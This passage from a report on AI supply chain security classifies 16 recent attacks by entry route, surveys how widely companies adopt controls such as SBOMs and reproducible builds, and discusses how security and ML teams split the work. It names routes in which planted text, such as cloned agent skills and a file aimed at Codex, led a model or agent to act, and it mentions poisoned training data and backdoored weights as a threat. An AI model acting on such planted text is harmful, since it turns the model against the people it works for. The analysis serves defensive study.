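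The differences so far concern what could go wrong. The next table sorts 16 attacks from 2025 and 2026 by entry route. An entry route counts as AI-specific if it relied on a model or agent acting on text.

| Entry route | Attacks | Kind of route |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked credentials | LiteLLM in March; LiteLLM in October; Mistral's Python package (probably); the tampered Claude Code extension | Conventional |
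| Abuse of a release pipeline | TanStack | Conventional |
| A flaw in ordinary program code | LiteLLM's failed key check; Mittwald's MCP server | Conventional |
| Impersonation or an unofficial component, with harmful code | The fake Llama and Qwen2 models; postmark-mcp; mcp-server-github; the fake crypto MCP servers | Conventional |
| Text for a model or agent to act on | The cloned Paperclip skills; the Mir2k and timdedid models; the text file aimed at Codex | Specific to AI, at least in part |

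By this count, 12 of the 16 routes were conventional, but the boundary is debatable. The fake Llama and Qwen2 models are counted as conventional because they contained ordinary harmful code. Counting anything hidden in a model repository as specific to AI would give ten conventional routes and six AI-specific ones. The Paperclip skills and the Mir2k models also relied partly on copied or tempting names, which is an old technique.

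An attack on an AI system can begin like a conventional supply chain attack but have a different target. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes attacks that use ordinary package weaknesses to insert harmless-looking code aimed at the model itself. A team's conventional security tools could therefore fail to detect the result.

Twelve of these 16 attacks used conventional routes, but the 16 are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers use those routes. Publicity favours some kinds of case, such as attacks on public packages. None of the 16 involved poisoned training data or a backdoor in weights, which could mean that these attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them. But security firms like to announce the first attack of a new kind, so attacks specific to AI may get a disproportionate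 share of attention. The cases do show that conventional weaknesses have been enough to compromise well-known AI companies and tools.

### Which controls companies have adopted

If ordinary controls carry over, it matters whether companies were already using them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports on interviews with 61 people at nine companies in 2022 and 2023. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on each of 73 tasks, where 0.25 means the task was just emerging, for example in one team's pilot, and 1 means full adoption. The table shows some of the averages.

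| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authentication | 1.00 |
| Automated security scanning | 0.97 |
| Updating dependencies | 0.44 |
| Using trusted repositories | 0.25 |
| Giving customers an SBOM | 0.19 |
| Preventing staff from bypassing component checks | 0.14 |
| Giving customers provenance records | 0.08 |
| Using suppliers' SBOMs | 0.03 |
| Reproducible builds | 0.03 |

An average of 0.03 is consistent with one company running a pilot and the other eight having nothing. These companies had mature security groups and were working on supply chain risk, so typical companies would probably have scored lower. The interviews are old, and some scores have probably risen since. Still, even careful companies had barely begun to use most of the controls that Google wants to extend to AI. The loss of reproducible builds for models also matters less in practice than in theory, since hardly any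 of these companies had them for ordinary software.

More recent evidence is sparser. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) covers a September 2025 summit of ten practitioners from eight organisations. It reports that few teams could use reproducible builds consistently and that many participants were unsure how to apply SLSA's levels. Some organisations blocked or tightly limited MCP connections by default, a blunt but effective control. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports limited adoption of both SBOMs and AI-BOMs, and attributes it to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the lists current.

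Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop that same month. Fourteen respondents (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Some respondents worked for the same organisation.

In interviews with 15 people for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), participants said they could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they could not get that assurance from their vendors. Three thought existing security measures could work for at least part of their AI. Participants objected to using ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, because it assesses a system at one point in time. This limitation applies to any software that changes between audits, and it affected LiteLLM's customers.

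### Who does the work, and where teams differ

At the September 2025 summit, participants said that developers choose most components and that security teams step in only when a scanner raises an alert. This works poorly for models, because scanners produce few useful alerts about weights or training data. Organisations relied on company agreements and internal checks to choose outside models, and legal approval and data location also affected the decision.

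Williams and Migues divide their 73 tasks among managers, security staff, developers, and IT and operations teams, with no separate role for the people who train models. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and keep the model in separate storage between stages. Plexal and GCSCC found that responsibility was often unclear where a company's own systems met outside services. In the retailer's case, the data team might assume the security team had checked a new base model when it had checked only the packages around it.

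Direct evidence of disagreements between security and machine-learning teams is scarce. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. It also cites a study of 72 participants, which found that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security and put functionality first. These findings suggest that the teams have different priorities and that both have gaps in their knowledge, but they don't show the teams disagreeing over particular controls.

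Security teams and researchers are most likely to disagree about how to train models. A security team wants a fixed, scripted process with every input declared in advance, while researchers often adjust the data and settings as they go. The teams may also use different words for similar things. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that machine-learning practitioners use "lineage" for the record of what happened to a dataset, while security staff use the broader term "provenance", which also covers the systems involved and the signatures. A data team could therefore truthfully report complete lineage for a model even if nobody had signed any of the records.
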